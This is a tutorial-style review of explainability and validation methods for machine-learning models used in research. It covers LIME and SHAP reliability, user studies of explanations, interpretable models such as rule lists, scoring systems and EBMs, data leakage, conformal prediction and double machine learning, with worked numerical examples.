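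The table of three income models illustrates their point. SHAP gives schooling a value of 10 in the flat model because the woman's prediction is 10 above average. If LIME considers only people with 13 to 15 years of schooling, it gives schooling a coefficient of zero because the predictions do not change within that range. Both describe the model correctly, but they answer different questions. The researcher therefore has to decide which question she is asking, and it would make no sense to average the two results or choose the more plausible one.

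Chowdhury and colleagues propose checking the feature rankings from LIME and SHAP against two simpler measures, and they applied these to a model that predicts whether a drilling site contains oil or gas. A feature's necessity is how often changing it alone changes the prediction. Its sufficiency is how often copying its value into cases with a different prediction gives them the original prediction. They found that a feature LIME or SHAP ranked above another was sometimes no more necessary or sufficient than the other. Both measures come from repeated queries to the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, but they may use unrealistic cases because they treat the features as independent.

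A single method can also give different explanations for nearly identical inputs. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) had noticed that this happened often while they were studying food security in Madagascar, and they measured it in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*. They used 253 records from the country's regions, each with 83 features such as rainfall, rice production and market prices, and models that sorted the records into four levels of malnutrition. For 30 test cases, they added a little random noise to the inputs ten times and scored how well the explanations before and after matched, with 1 meaning that the explanation did not change.

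For a random forest, SHAP scored 0.90 and LIME 0.70. For boosted trees, the scores were 0.98 and 0.66, and for a neural network, 0.69 and 0.74. The researchers used TreeSHAP, which involves no sampling, for the first two models and Kernel SHAP for the neural network. Random sampling may account for part of the instability of LIME and Kernel SHAP.

The highest score is less impressive than it looks because it counts a list of zeros that stays the same after the noise as perfectly stable. TreeSHAP gave every feature a value of zero in some cases where the boosted trees were almost certain of their prediction. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret these lists as a sign that the model is overconfident. However, by the efficiency property, a list of zeros can be right only if the prediction equals the average prediction, so a researcher who gets one should check the calculation before concluding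 that no feature matters. The models' accuracy scores did not reveal this problem, since all three had an AUC (a measure of how well a model separates the groups, with a maximum of 1) above 0.99. The dataset is small, though, with only three records in the mildest group.

Explanations can also change when a researcher switches to another model that predicts about equally well. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models to predict Californian house values and another 85 to predict the quality of red wines. They kept the 16 house models and 27 wine models whose mean squared error was within 15 per cent of the best. They then checked whether SHAP and LIME explanations matched what happened when they changed the features. The table shows how often each expectation failed.

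| Expectation | Houses: SHAP | Houses: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models have the same top feature, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
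| Changing a feature with almost no attributed importance has almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in the same proportion as their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The feature rankings were much better than random ones, which makes them useful for separating the most important features from the least important. The attribution sizes were less reliable. If income has twice the attribution of age, changing income would not necessarily move the prediction twice as far as changing age would.

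The third row matters most for someone comparing models. With SHAP, the top feature differed between two models in about a tenth of comparisons, and in most of those the models did not differ in sensitivity the way the explanations implied. Spieker and colleagues suspect that many such differences come from the explanation method. With LIME, the top feature was almost always the same for both models, but it is unclear whether the models really agreed or LIME failed to detect their differences.

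Some of these failures occur because the test does not match SHAP's purpose. In a linear regression, a person with exactly average schooling has a SHAP value of zero for schooling, however large the coefficient. Changing her schooling would still change the prediction, so a correctly calculated SHAP value would fail the test. Spieker and colleagues accept that a violation does not necessarily mean the method is wrong. Still, a researcher who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed cannot read the answer from the SHAP value.

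All these tests depend on the model's builder being honest, but someone with something to hide can design a model so that LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations of it.

### Whether explanations help people notice errors

An accurate explanation is of little use if its readers misunderstand it. In the experiment with planted shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether a model that identified dog breeds was ready for use. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The researchers warned half the groups about possible shortcuts.

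None of the explanations helped people detect the flawed models without the warning. Concept activation was the only method that helped people who had the warning, and it helped only with visible signals. It measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes, so it tests a suspicion the user already has.

Earlier research had found similar difficulties. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others as evidence that people struggle to find such flaws. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues reported in 2020 that data scientists could misread explanation tools and trust them too much, even dismissing suspicious results.

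A larger study found that the design of an explanation matters. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) surveyed 818 people, most with little or no experience of machine learning. Each participant saw seven decisions by a model that recommended loans, each with a chart explaining it. The model was biased. In one case, it approved one applicant and rejected another who differed only in sex.

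Participants answered questions about what the model had decided and which features had pushed it towards that decision. They scored an average of 39.0 with charts that displayed the size and direction of each feature's effect, and 23.5 with charts from which they had to work these out. Scores were highest with LIME's chart, followed by two SHAP charts. People who understood the model better were more likely to see it as biased, and those who saw it as biased trusted it less.

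To test whether the charts caused these differences, Kaufman and colleagues changed one thing at a time. Adding numbers to a chart of curves raised understanding by 0.68 standard deviations and the perception of bias by 0.22, and lowered trust by 0.26. Replacing the biased model with a fairer one raised trust by 0.44, as it should. But trust also rose, by 0.20, when people saw a more complicated chart of the biased model. This chart showed extra curves when people moved the mouse over a feature. It lowered the perception of bias by 0.27 and barely changed understanding. A company could therefore make a biased model look more trustworthy without saying anything false about it.

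Every participant in the study saw some kind of chart, so it can't show whether having an explanation is better than having none. Participants may also have suspected discrimination as soon as they saw sex among the features, and some called even the fairer model discriminatory. Few readers of a research paper would be as alert to a model's reliance on, say, the date of an interview.

Studies that include a group without explanations have mostly found that explanations bring little benefit. In Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted whether adults earned more than a threshold or whether students would pass a course. All of them saw a language model's prediction, and three quarters also read its written explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly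 change people's accuracy. People followed the model's predictions more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, and much of the increase with explanations came from cases in which the model was wrong.

The analysis of right and wrong predictions was exploratory, and the language model was explaining its own predictions, not describing SHAP's output. But the finding about accuracy agrees with a 2022 review by Max Schemmer and colleagues, who found that explanations based on features or rules often add no benefit over showing the prediction alone. Marusich and colleagues also mention an exception, an experiment at an art festival in which explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms.

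Researchers increasingly use language models to turn SHAP values into ordinary prose. In one study, Lukassen and colleagues had language models grade 660 written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. The average grade was 4.28 out of 5 when the explanations were written with either SHAP or LIME values, and 4.24 when they were written without them. Evidently, a fluent explanation could get a high grade even if its writer had no information about what the forecasting model relied on.

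*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the texts helped with five tasks, collecting 2,730 judgements. The readers were again language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for people. In one task, they estimated the size of a forecast's error. They were right 42 per cent of the time with the SHAP values and the forecasting model's accuracy scores, and 39 per cent when they also had a text, a difference that chance could easily explain. A text about a different week's forecast raised their confidence about as much as the right one, although the evidence for the wrong text's effect was borderline.

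The texts' only clear effect on accuracy was harmful. The researchers corrupted some of the inputs, for example by making electricity use in the weeks before a winter forecast implausibly low, and asked the readers which forecasts were reliable. The readers flagged 30 per cent of the forecasts based on corrupted data when they had no text, but only 15 per cent when they had one. The texts had described the distorted SHAP values accurately and made them sound reasonable.

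These results show a risk for anyone who adds such texts to a research report. A SHAP value can accurately describe how a model processed a wrong number, and a well-written paragraph about it may make readers less likely to notice the error. However, the results are not direct evidence about people, and both language models are far behind the best of late 2026, which may be better at spotting corrupted data.

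### Explanations as debugging tools

Explanations have nevertheless exposed real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image model was recognising wolves by the snow in the background, and that a model for classifying religious discussions relied on message headers.

These successes were possible partly because people could recognise the shortcut, such as a patch of snow or the word "Posting", and easily see that it had nothing to do with the question. The shortcut was also common, so a researcher looking at ordinary cases was likely to come across it. Someone who looked only at X-rays without the hospital's tag would have had no clear warning.

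Survey data share some of these advantages because each feature has a name. If a model of household income gives great weight to the questionnaire version, a sociologist can see at once that something is wrong. Interviewers may have used the longer version in richer districts, for example. A shortcut is harder to recognise when the feature seems plausible, such as a health variable that really records how often people visit a doctor.

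Adebayo and colleagues advise researchers who suspect a shortcut to choose cases that contain it and explain the prediction they think it causes. In the X-ray example, that means choosing images with the tag and asking what pushed the prediction towards "pre-puberty". Averaging attributions over a random sample could hide the problem if few images have the tag.

Once an explanation has raised a suspicion, the researcher can test it without relying further on the explanation. She can add the tag to images that lack it and count how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to confirm that their networks were flawed. The sociologist can switch the questionnaire version in her data, measure how much the predicted incomes change, and then retrain the model without that feature. If accuracy falls sharply on districts where everyone received the same version, the original model had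 probably learned less about income than its test score suggested.

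## Using models that can be read directly

An explanation is separate from the model it describes, so researchers have to test it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that people making important decisions should avoid this problem by using interpretable models. Her examples come from courts, hospitals and banks, but a researcher who must defend an estimate to referees has a similar reason to want a model they can read.

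### Rudin's argument

An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it for making predictions. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong. One that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and a reader who does not know which cases those are cannot fully trust the explanation or the model.

A second model can also match the first model's predictions while calculating them differently. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. A second model could reproduce most of its predictions using race, leading people to conclude wrongly that the first model uses race too. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

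This argument is strongest against surrogate models, which imitate the whole black box. An accumulated local effects curve describes only part of a model's behaviour, but it can describe that part correctly. Rudin would call many such outputs "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

She adds that people are more likely to make mistakes when they use complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of defendants will have at least one error in their record. The score also does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who does not know this cannot adjust for it.

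These arguments would be weaker if readable models were much less accurate than black-box models. Rudin claims that the difference is usually small when the data come in tables with meaningful features.

### Rule lists and sparse trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the list that minimises

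(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. For defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced this model:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
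3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On these data, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS.

The same formula works for sparse decision trees, with the number of end points replacing the number of rules. Standard tree-growing programs choose one split at a time and do not revise earlier ones, so they may use 200 conditions when five would be enough. Finding the best small model is much harder because there are too many candidates to try each one. CORELS uses mathematical proofs to rule out large groups of lists, and it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

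### Scoring systems

Doctors have long used scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points to estimate a risk. RiskSLIM, another algorithm described by Rudin, chooses the points from data. It minimises the usual loss for logistic regression plus a penalty for every feature that receives points. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary logistic regression also produces whole-number points, but tends to make the model less accurate.

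One of its models predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It adds one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least five, one for any arrest under a local ordinance and one for being aged 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts one point for being 40 or over.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

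A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has an estimated risk of 73.1 per cent. A 30-year-old with the same record scores 1 and has an estimated risk of 50 per cent.

### Generalised additive models

A generalised additive model replaces the straight lines of a regression with curves. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives the general form:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

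Each function f turns the value of one feature into a score, and the model adds the scores to a constant, β₀. For a yes-or-no outcome, g converts a probability into log-odds, so the total is on the log-odds scale.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds these curves from boosted trees, cycling through the features many times. Because each tree uses only one feature, the program can add up all the trees for a feature such as blood pressure and plot them as one curve.

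Suppose an EBM predicts the risk of a disease, and its blood pressure curve has these heights:

| Systolic blood pressure | Under 120 | 120–139 | 140–159 | 160 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.4 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.9 |

The constant is −2.0, and a patient gets +0.8 for her age and −0.2 for her weight. With a blood pressure of 150, her total is −2.0 + 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.5 = −0.9, which corresponds to a risk of 29 per cent. With a blood pressure of 130, her total would be −1.4 and her risk 20 per cent. Moving from 130 to 150 adds 0.5 to every patient's total, which multiplies the odds of disease by about 1.6.

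The curve also shows whether the prediction rises or falls around a patient's value, which a single SHAP value does not show. But in this model, blood pressure has the same effect on the log-odds at every age. To let the effect vary with age, an EBM can add terms for pairs of features, such as f(age, blood pressure), which researchers plot as two-dimensional maps.

### The cost in accuracy

EBMs often predict about as well as boosted trees. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared models on 40 datasets and found an average AUC of 0.919 for EBMs and 0.917 for both LightGBM and XGBoost, two popular versions of boosted trees. More compact rule-based models scored between 0.905 and 0.912. Rudin gives a similar example from credit scoring. In a 2018 competition, the company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and explain it, but interpretable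 models predicted defaults as well as the black boxes did, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

Simpler models can perform much worse than complex ones, depending on the dataset. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models by their F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On one dataset, logistic regression, a simple model, scored 0.70 and the more complex XGBoost scored 0.72. On another, logistic regression scored 0.48 and XGBoost 0.94. Single decision trees, which are also simple, scored below XGBoost on all seven datasets.

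The choice of readable model matters more for predicting quantities than for sorting cases into groups. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were the most accurate, and linear models were among the worst. For sorting cases into two groups, EBMs had only a slight advantage, and no ranking of the methods held across datasets.

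Since Rudin wrote, the best black boxes have improved. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, and can make predictions for a new table without the usual fitting. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks them against older methods using Elo ratings from chess. A gap of 400 points means the higher-rated model should win ten times for every loss (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, *TabArena*, 2025).

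| Model | Elo on 44 regression datasets | Elo on 98 classification datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,498 | 1,405 |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,144 | 1,113 |
| Random forest, tuned | 917 | 940 |
| Linear model, tuned | 741 | 918 |

When the task is to predict a quantity, LightGBM should therefore beat a linear model on about ten datasets out of eleven. For classification, a random forest, which can't be read directly, has almost no advantage over a linear model. The ratings measure how often a model wins, and the margins may be small. The comparison on 40 datasets included no foundation models, so it does not show that EBMs can match the best current black boxes.

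These averages may not apply to a particular study. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A researcher could report this too, so that referees can see how much more accurate the black box is.

Reading a model can also lead to better data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Interpreting the results exposed problems in the dataset, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

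### Images, sound and text

Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech. An additive model needs features that mean the same thing in every case. The top left pixel may show sky in one photograph and a wall in another, so a curve for that pixel would be useless.

Her group has tried to make neural networks for images partly readable. One of their networks, which identifies birds, learns typical parts of each kind of bird during training, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It classifies a new photograph by scoring how closely parts of the image resemble these examples and adding up the scores. So far, such networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were based on. A person can see which parts the network matched, but the similarity scores still come from layers that nobody can read.

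Text is similar, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A model that adds up a score for each word is readable but cannot distinguish "not corrupt" from "corrupt" unless someone gives it phrases as features. It may still be good enough for some tasks, as the older methods were for college admissions essays.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin has a theory of why accurate, readable models should be common. Many different models may predict almost equally well on the same data. Researchers call them the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Spieker and colleagues define it as every model f that satisfies

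error(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × (lowest error found)

where ε is the tolerance, such as 0.15. A limited amount of data cannot single out one best model, so the set may be large. The larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to include a readable model. Rudin presents this as a hypothesis, supported by the fact that very different algorithms often perform about equally well.

The housing results from Spieker and colleagues are weaker evidence against her than they first seem, because the candidate models did not include an EBM. All the models in the Rashomon set were boosted trees, and no linear model came close enough to be included. Koike tested an EBM with pair terms on the same data, and its mean squared error was about 0.21, below the cut-off of 0.23. The comparison is rough because the two studies divided the data differently, but it suggests that a readable model can be missing from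 the set simply because nobody tried one.

A large Rashomon set is less helpful to a researcher who wants to learn from the model. Suppose a sociologist finds a short rule list that predicts poverty from schooling and age. Another list, using occupation and region, might be just as accurate. Each list shows exactly how it makes its predictions, but the two suggest different explanations of poverty. Rudin acknowledges that linear models with closely correlated features can be as unstable as single trees.

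She regards this instability as an advantage, because an expert can choose the version that makes most sense. That is reasonable for a hospital that needs a usable risk score, but a sociologist may be tempted to choose the list that fits her theory and present it as evidence. She would do better to report what the accurate models have in common, or how much they differ, as Fisher and colleagues did for the importance of race in COMPAS scores.

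### Objections to readable models

Reading a model correctly does not reveal what causes the outcome. Liang recounts a study of pneumonia patients in which a rule-based model classified people with asthma as low-risk. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to admit could have denied people with asthma the treatment that kept them alive. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule. They chose logistic regression over a more accurate neural network, which might have learned similar patterns that they could not see.

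Some models are readable only in principle. Koike points out that the maps for pairs of features are often too irregular for an expert to interpret or compare with existing knowledge. At the default setting Koike used, an EBM with 13 features can have 13 curves and 65 maps. With the 15,000 features in the survey of American families, the curves alone would be too many to read. Trees can also be too large to read. Billa and colleagues limited theirs to six levels because deeper ones would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

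Simplifying a model can build in a false assumption. On data about bicycle rentals, an EBM without pair terms had a typical error of about 100, compared with 49 with them. Koike attributes such differences to strong interactions between features. For example, if rush hour increases rentals on working days but not at weekends, a single curve for the time of day will be wrong on both. Koike's own model adds up 15 smooth hills or valleys, each based on at most two features. Its error of 66 was higher than that of the EBM with pair terms, but a person could check its shapes.

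There is also no agreed test of whether a model is interpretable. *No silver bullet* argues that a rigorous definition is unlikely to be widely accepted, and that even interpretable models need explaining. A path through a decision tree can include tests that make no difference to the prediction, so reading every step may mislead a reader about what mattered. Wetzel and colleagues describe a similar dispute over whether linear models are as easy to interpret as their reputation suggests.

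Finally, some problems may be too complex for a readable model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* makes this point and cites Watson and colleagues' argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin replies that she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but her experience is mainly with data in tables.

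### Using black boxes to improve economic theories

An economic theory is also a readable model, usually with a few parameters that each have a meaning. Liang describes how economists can use a black box to find where a theory fails, then correct the theory and predict with the corrected version.

Liang and Drew Fudenberg did this in 2019 with games in which two players each choose one action. A leading theory, Level-1, assumes that each player expects the opponent to choose at random and picks the action with the highest average payoff. Suppose one action pays 10 or 0, depending on the opponent's choice, and another always pays 4. The first averages 5, so the theory predicts that people will choose it.

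A machine-learning algorithm predicted people's choices better than the theory. Fudenberg and Liang looked at the games where only the algorithm was right and saw that people were avoiding risk, so they added risk aversion to the theory. If a payoff is worth its square root to the player, for instance, the risky action is worth (√10 + √0)/2, or about 1.6, and the safe one is worth √4, or 2, so the theory now predicts the safe choice. The revised theory matched the algorithm's accuracy and also predicted well in new experiments.

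They also trained an algorithm to predict how accurate the original theory would be in a given game. They used it to find new games where the theory was likely to fail, then had people play them. The theory did predict poorly in these games, and people's choices followed a consistent pattern that another model explained better.

In both cases, the algorithm found the failures, but a person had to work out what they had in common. Peterson and colleagues (2021) instead let the algorithm fill in part of the theory. They kept the standard formula for choosing between gambles, in which people weight the value of each prize by how likely it seems to them. A neural network learned how people value money and perceive probabilities, and the formula combined the two.

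The theory may still be the better choice for predicting behaviour in a new setting. Andrews and colleagues (2024) found that black boxes predicted people's attitudes to risk better than economic models when the training and test data came from the same setting. When the data came from different settings, the black boxes did worse on average, and the economic models predicted better when the new setting involved different lotteries.

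## Checking results without looking inside the model

When no readable model is accurate enough for a study, a researcher can use a black box and defend her results through the study's design. She can test the model on cases that were not used to train it, put a margin of error around each prediction, or arrange a causal analysis so that the model's errors have little effect on the final estimate. Each approach has a mathematical guarantee that holds under certain assumptions about the data, even if nobody understands the model.

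### Held-out tests and data leakage

If the test cases are a random sample from a population, the model's error rate on them is an unbiased estimate of its error rate in that population. The margin of error comes from a textbook formula:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / m)

where p is the error rate on the test cases and m is their number. A model that misclassifies 100 of 1,000 test cases has an error rate of 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 8 to 12 per cent. The calculation is the same for a regression and a neural network.

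The guarantee fails when the model has had access to information that it would not have for new cases, a problem called data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe several ways it happens. The same patient may appear in both the training and the test data. A feature may be a proxy for the outcome, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Kapoor and Narayanan also count testing on the wrong population as leakage, as in an autism study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

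In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts do not show what share of all papers have the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the 2023 count a lower bound because most of the reviews they drew on had examined only the papers' text, not their code.

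Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study was the prediction of civil wars. Several political scientists had reported that random forests and similar complex models were far better at this than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers with complete code and data, and discovered errors in exactly the four that reported an advantage for the complex models. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. This method can use the outcome to estimate a missing value, so that a country at war is given a value typical of other countries at war. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

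Leakage remains common in some fields. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, reviewed 95 papers on diagnosing schizophrenia from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Researchers usually cut each recording into short segments. If they divide the segments at random between training and test sets, the model can learn to recognise individual people instead of the illness. The median best reported accuracy was 97 per cent for analyses with leakage and 86 per cent for those without.

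Those analyses differed in other ways too, so Racz and Csukly compared both ways of dividing the segments on the same data. On recordings from 28 people, half of them patients, boosted trees were 97 per cent accurate when the segments were divided at random and 65 per cent accurate when each person's segments stayed together. The accuracy of a recent neural network, pretrained on a large collection of recordings, fell from 98 to 73 per cent.

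Leaky results also end up in reviews. *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates* (van de Mortel and van Wingen, 2025) re-examined a comparison of brain scans with ordinary clinical data for predicting whether depression treatment will work. It found signs of leakage in 45 per cent of the brain-scan studies. Without the suspect studies, the scans still predicted better, but by a smaller and less certain margin. A more reassuring review, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, rated 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage, but it relied on the methods the studies reported, and nobody could have found the civil war errors by reading the papers.

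Some forms of leakage do much more damage than others. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran correct and leaky versions of the same analyses on up to 2,047 datasets. Rescaling the features before dividing the data, which textbooks commonly warn against, raised the AUC by less than 0.005. Choosing among models by their test scores raised it by an average of 0.040, and reporting the best of ten random starting points raised it by 0.045. The second effect disappeared in datasets with 5,000 cases, so it mainly affects small studies. Roth studied ordinary tables with independent rows, and the ranking may differ for images, text or repeated observations of the same people.

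### Lockboxes and external tests

Researchers can prevent some leakage by locking away part of the data until a single final evaluation. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* recommends this "lockbox" and external validation, which means testing the finished model on a different dataset. The two checks can give different results. In a competition to detect autism from brain scans, the best entries reached an AUC of about 0.80 on the organisers' private test set. According to *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, they scored 0.72 on scans from a site that the organisers added later. Their score could differ again at a third site.

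Language models make it harder to know which data are new. A model that forecasts a company's share price from a 2015 headline may have been trained on news from 2016. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, show that a test measures performance on new cases only if the model's training data do not overlap with the researcher's sample. Many companies keep their training data secret, so Ludwig and colleagues suggest using a model with fixed, published weights and testing it only on documents that appeared after its release. (When a language model measures something instead of predicting it, they require a hand-labelled sample.)

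Training on later data can make forecasts look better or worse. *DatedGPT* (2026) reports that, among language models with yearly training cut-offs, those whose training covered the outcome period had a significant advantage in predicting share returns. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with models trained on American share returns instead of text. In the United States, training on later years made forecasts less accurate for 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecasting horizon. A researcher therefore cannot correct for this leakage by subtracting a standard amount from the score. Even when leakage lowers the score, the test does not show how well anyone could have forecast at the time.

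### Conformal prediction

A test score gives the average error over many cases. Conformal prediction turns the same kind of data into a margin of error for each new prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out a recipe that works with any model. For a numerical outcome such as income, it has four steps:

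1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Use it to predict the outcomes of n other cases, called the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For each new case, report the prediction plus or minus that error.

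Suppose a model predicts the incomes of nine people in the calibration set, and its errors, in thousands, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 20. For intervals that should contain the true income 80 per cent of the time, α is 0.2 and k is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-smallest error is 12, so a tenth person with a predicted income of 50 thousand gets an interval from 38 to 62 thousand.

This works because the tenth person's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all ten errors. It has an 80 per cent chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than 12 and the interval contains her true income. The argument does not depend on how the model produced its predictions. In general, if there are no ties,

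1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains the outcome) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

This guarantee holds even for a bad model, but its errors are large, so its intervals are wide. For a 95 per cent interval to rule out any incomes, the calibration set must have at least 19 people. With only nine, for example, k = 10, but there is no tenth error, so the interval would have to include every possible income.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution would be the same in any order. Independent random draws from one population satisfy it. The assumption may fail when a model is calibrated on incomes from 2019 and applied to incomes from 2021, because its errors may tend to be larger on the new data.

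The coverage is also only an average. If the intervals work for 95 per cent of the nine tenths of people who live in cities and for 45 per cent of the tenth who live in the countryside, the overall figure is still 90 per cent:

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90

A sociologist of rural poverty could easily be misled by intervals that were valid for the country as a whole.

A guarantee of 90 per cent coverage for every possible combination of features would be better, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that no useful method can provide one without further assumptions when features vary continuously. The data will almost never include someone with exactly the same features as a new person, so outcomes for that exact combination could be quite different without the data showing it. A method that covered every such possibility would need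 intervals of infinite average length.

Researchers can, however, guarantee coverage for groups they choose in advance by repeating the calibration separately for each group. The sociologist would sort the model's errors for rural people alone and use the result only for rural people. Each group needs at least about 1/α calibration cases, or roughly ten for 90 per cent coverage, for its intervals to be useful.

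### Double machine learning

Causal effects need a different approach, because researchers have no list of true effects to compare a model's estimates with. Double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues set out in 2018, uses black-box models to adjust for other features and then estimates the effect with an ordinary regression.

Lundberg and colleagues describe an application by Dube and colleagues (2020) to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks such as labelling images. Dube and colleagues asked how much faster workers take up a task if it pays more. Well-paid tasks may also be longer or duller, so a simple comparison would be unfair. The data included each task's title, keywords and time limit, but no theory specifies how these affect the reward or how quickly people sign up.

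The standard version of the method assumes a partially linear model:

Y = θD + g(X) + ε

D = m(X) + v

Here Y is the number of hours a task stays on the website, D is the reward in cents, and X is the task's other features. The number θ is the effect of one extra cent of reward on Y. The functions g and m can have any shape, so a researcher might estimate them with random forests or neural networks. The terms v and ε are the remaining variation, where v averages zero for any given features, and ε averages zero for any given features and reward.

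Let ℓ(X) be the average number of hours for tasks with features X. Averaging the first equation over those tasks gives ℓ(X) = θm(X) + g(X). Subtracting this from the first equation removes g:

Y − ℓ(X) = θ[D − m(X)] + ε

The effect is therefore the slope of a regression of one residual (the difference between an actual and a predicted value) on another. To estimate it, the researcher divides the tasks into, say, five parts. She uses four to train one model that predicts hours from X and another that predicts the reward from X, then calculates both models' residuals on the fifth. She repeats this, leaving out a different part each time, until every task has residuals from models that were not trained on it. Without this procedure, called cross-fitting, a model that had memorised the rewards would leave residuals close to zero and erase the variation that the regression needs.

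Four invented tasks show the last step:

| Task | Reward: actual, predicted | Reward residual | Hours: actual, predicted | Hours residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 20 | +10 | 50, 56 | −6 |
| B | 15, 25 | −10 | 64, 60 | +4 |
| C | 60, 40 | +20 | 31, 40 | −9 |
| D | 30, 50 | −20 | 46, 35 | +11 |

θ̂ = Σ(reward residual × hours residual) / Σ(reward residual)² = −500 / 1,000 = −0.5

On this estimate, each extra cent shortens a task's time on the website by half an hour. The standard error is

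√(Σ r²e²) / Σ r²

where r is the reward residual and e is the part of the hours residual that the slope does not account for (−1, −1, +1 and +1 in the example). This gives √1,000 / 1,000, or about 0.03. A real study would need far more than four tasks for the formula to be reliable.

The standard error is valid even though nobody can read the two models, because their mistakes largely cancel. If Δm and Δℓ are the errors in the predicted reward and the predicted hours, the bias they cause in the slope is approximately

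average of [Δm × (Δℓ − θΔm)] / average of r²

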